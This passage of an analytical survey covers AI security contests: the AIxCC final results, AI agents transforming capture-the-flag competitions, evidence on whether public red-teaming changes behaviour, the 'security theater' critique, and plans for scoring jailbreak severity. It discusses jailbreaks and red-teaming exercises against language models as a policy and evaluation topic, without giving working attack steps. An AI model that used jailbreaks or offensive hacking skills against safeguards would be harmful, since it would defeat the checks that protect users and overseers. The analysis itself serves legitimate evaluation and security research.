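Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. They are a different group from the Cybench team, and several of them work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system. They found that many points depended on whether a system kept running:

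| Team | Score | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Failed on every challenge from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Stalled after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | Stalled after the fourth phase, and lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | Lost 13.5 points for wrong submissions |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Several system faults, including a wrongly set budget for language models |
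| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | A bug lost most of its points for repairs |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | The main computer ran out of memory and the system stopped |

Trail of Bits and Theori probably stalled because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A low score can therefore mean that a system was bad at finding flaws or only that it crashed. Zhang and colleagues say the scores cannot distinguish between the two. Theori would also have come second without the penalty for wrong submissions.

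Fuzzing, a standard testing method, found 34 of the same 63 planted flaws on its own, without a language model. The finalists also found many flaws that fuzzing missed.

DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, so other people can run and improve them. That is probably worth more than the ranking. The contest gave software maintainers tools they can use, rather than the list of failures that a safeguard contest produces.

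### When agents enter contests for people

Benchmarks have long taken their tasks from human contests, but agents are now changing those contests. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025–26 season from the University of Warwick. At DiceCTF 2026, language models solved almost every challenge in the category for taking control of running software, which is among the hardest anywhere. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved about eight gigabytes of data that the organisers handed out physically, a video game on a real console, and manipulating the organisers in person.

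Some organisers had not noticed how much had changed. Before one beginners' contest, they told Macaulay and colleagues that language models were not much help and that no policy was needed. An agent the researchers built afterwards solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes. The study draws on three interviews, public forums and the researchers' own experience as players, so it is good evidence of what happened at particular contests but not of how common such cases are.

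Organisers have responded in very different ways:

| Contest | Rule on AI | Difficulty or result |
|---|---|---|
| DiceCTF 2026 | None | Serious competitors effectively needed AI |
| DEF CON qualifiers 2026 | Allowed, but not to solve a challenge outright | Teams describe their own use |
| KalmarCTF | Separate ranking for people who declare that they used none | No prizes in that ranking |
| RitzSec | Limited use, with no challenge solved entirely by AI | About 100 teams banned afterwards |
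| LakeCTF, held in person | No AI or search engines | Works only when everyone is in one room |

RitzSec's organisers asked teams eligible for prizes to explain their solutions in writing, and interviewed the top teams. They also looked for invented flags, which models submit far more often than people do. They looked more closely at teams that solved challenges unusually fast, but never banned a team for speed alone.

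When teams use AI agents in hacking contests, the main thing benchmark designers lose is a reliable comparison with people. Cybench rates a challenge by how long the first team took to solve it. If people would need two hours for a challenge but a team's agent solves it in five minutes, a benchmark built from that contest would list it as a five-minute task. A later model that solved it would look much weaker than it was. Contest rankings have the same problem, because finishing in the top 10% may now mean beating other people's agents.

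Live contests remain useful for avoiding leaked answers because their challenges are new. But some organisers now write challenges to defeat AI. A benchmark made mostly from those would underestimate how well models do on ordinary tasks, and a challenge that uses a physical console is hard to include in any benchmark. Testers also need the organisers' permission to enter an agent in contests whose rules forbid AI.

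Finals where staff can watch the players could still supply reliable human times. They have far fewer teams than online contests, and mostly very good ones, so they would show how fast experts are, but not ordinary participants. Organisers of online contests could help by publishing which teams declared they used no AI, though they can't fully check those declarations.

The supply of challenges may also shrink. One player told Macaulay and colleagues that the scene was already contracting before AI sped up the decline, and an organiser said that experienced players had refused to compete unless AI was banned. Three interviews are too few to establish a decline, but benchmark designers who rely on volunteers to write new challenges have reason to watch for one.

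### Does it change what people do?

Organisers often say that public red-teaming raises awareness, but most of the available figures describe attendance. DARPA (2024) counted more than 12,500 visits to the exhibition at its semifinal. The 2023 DEF CON contest had White House support, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) presented it as part of the administration's work on AI safety. Attendance shows that many people were interested, but not whether they changed their security habits afterwards, such as their choice of passwords.

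DARPA's programme manager said in 2025 that people in the field had gone from sceptics to "advocates and adopters", but he gave no figures and had a stake in the contest's success. Specific changes in what people did are better evidence. The finalists produced 11 repairs for real flaws, and DARPA set aside $1.4 million to help teams bring their systems into use. These are practical results, whether or not the contest made anyone outside it more aware of the danger.

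The 2024 DEF CON event also led to a change in OLMo's model card. A participant showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the judges added a warning to the card. The developer's other documents, which participants had not seen, already ruled out this use. McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of the model to benefit from the reports, but they wrote within about two months of the event, too soon to know whether that happened.

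AISI's Zero Energy test had a clearer effect on official advice. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and treat it as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He expected open-weight models with abilities similar to Astra's to appear during 2027.

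The NCSC responded to the result, but AISI published it on 1 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many organisations have reviewed their analyses, or whether those reviews led them to install updates faster. Even a rise in reviews would be hard to attribute to Zero Energy, since the summer's attack on Hugging Face could also have prompted them.

Someone could measure a lasting effect by asking a sample of organisations when they last reviewed their risks and why, then asking again six months later and checking how quickly they repaired known flaws. The university contest with the AI assistant surveyed participants before and immediately after the event, which can capture what they thought of it but not what they did the following year. Without a later check, claims that these events raise awareness are plausible but untested.

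### The charge of "security theater"

The best-known criticism is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), who examined six exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON contest, and more than 100 research papers. They argue that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that does little to provide it. But they don't dismiss every public event. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

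Only half of the six exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, and developers often didn't explain how they had fixed the problems. None of the exercises stopped a release, but an exercise can still be useful if the company fixes the flaws before release. Without details of the fixes, outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

Critics can also object that nobody can repeat the findings. A prompt that works once may fail the next time, and a participant with a few minutes per task has an incentive to use the easiest trick. The 2024 DEF CON event largely addressed this by recording everything and requiring evidence of repeated failure. Gray Swan's benchmark also lets testers try the same attacks on later models. But companies may train their models to resist these attacks, so the benchmark needs new ones from time to time, which the organisers plan to collect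 through further contests.

Company control over the scope is harder to avoid. At the 2024 event, the developer's staff helped decide what counted as a flaw and could change the prizes halfway through. Gray Swan's contest was more independent because government institutes oversaw the judging, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its sponsors. McGregor and colleagues want legal protection for people who test models in good faith, even where the company has no programme for them. This would let outsiders investigate questions a company would rather leave out.

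Developers have no duty to fix what participants find, and this is the objection with the weakest answer. A developer can thank the participants, pay the prizes and leave the model as it was. Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers state who is responsible for fixing problems and how the fixes will be checked. A company could also promise to answer every serious finding by a fixed date, including those it decides not to act on. That would cost little compared with the contest itself and would make it much easier to tell a useful exercise from a publicity event.

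### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Safeguard contests usually count jailbreaks without measuring how much harm each could do. A jailbreak that gets a model to write a rude email may count the same as one that gets it to hack a hospital. Axios reported that in July 2026, when Anthropic made its Fable 5 model available again, the company said it was creating a common benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners that would judge jailbreaks by their outcomes and impact.

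Such a benchmark would have to combine tests of safeguards with tests of hacking ability, because the same jailbreak might be nearly harmless on a model that can't write a working attack and very dangerous on one that can. The partners would also have to decide how much weight to give the skill a jailbreak requires and how often it works. A jailbreak that only gives people information they could easily find elsewhere should score low, even when the answer looks alarming.

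A common scale for jailbreak severity would help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and contest organisers could use it to pay more for the serious ones. But the companies designing the scale also sell the models being tested, and they would benefit if it rated most jailbreaks as minor. Outside researchers should therefore be able to see the scoring method, even if the jailbreaks themselves stay private. The July announcement described work in progress, and it is unconfirmed whether the partners had finished or published the benchmark by December 2026.
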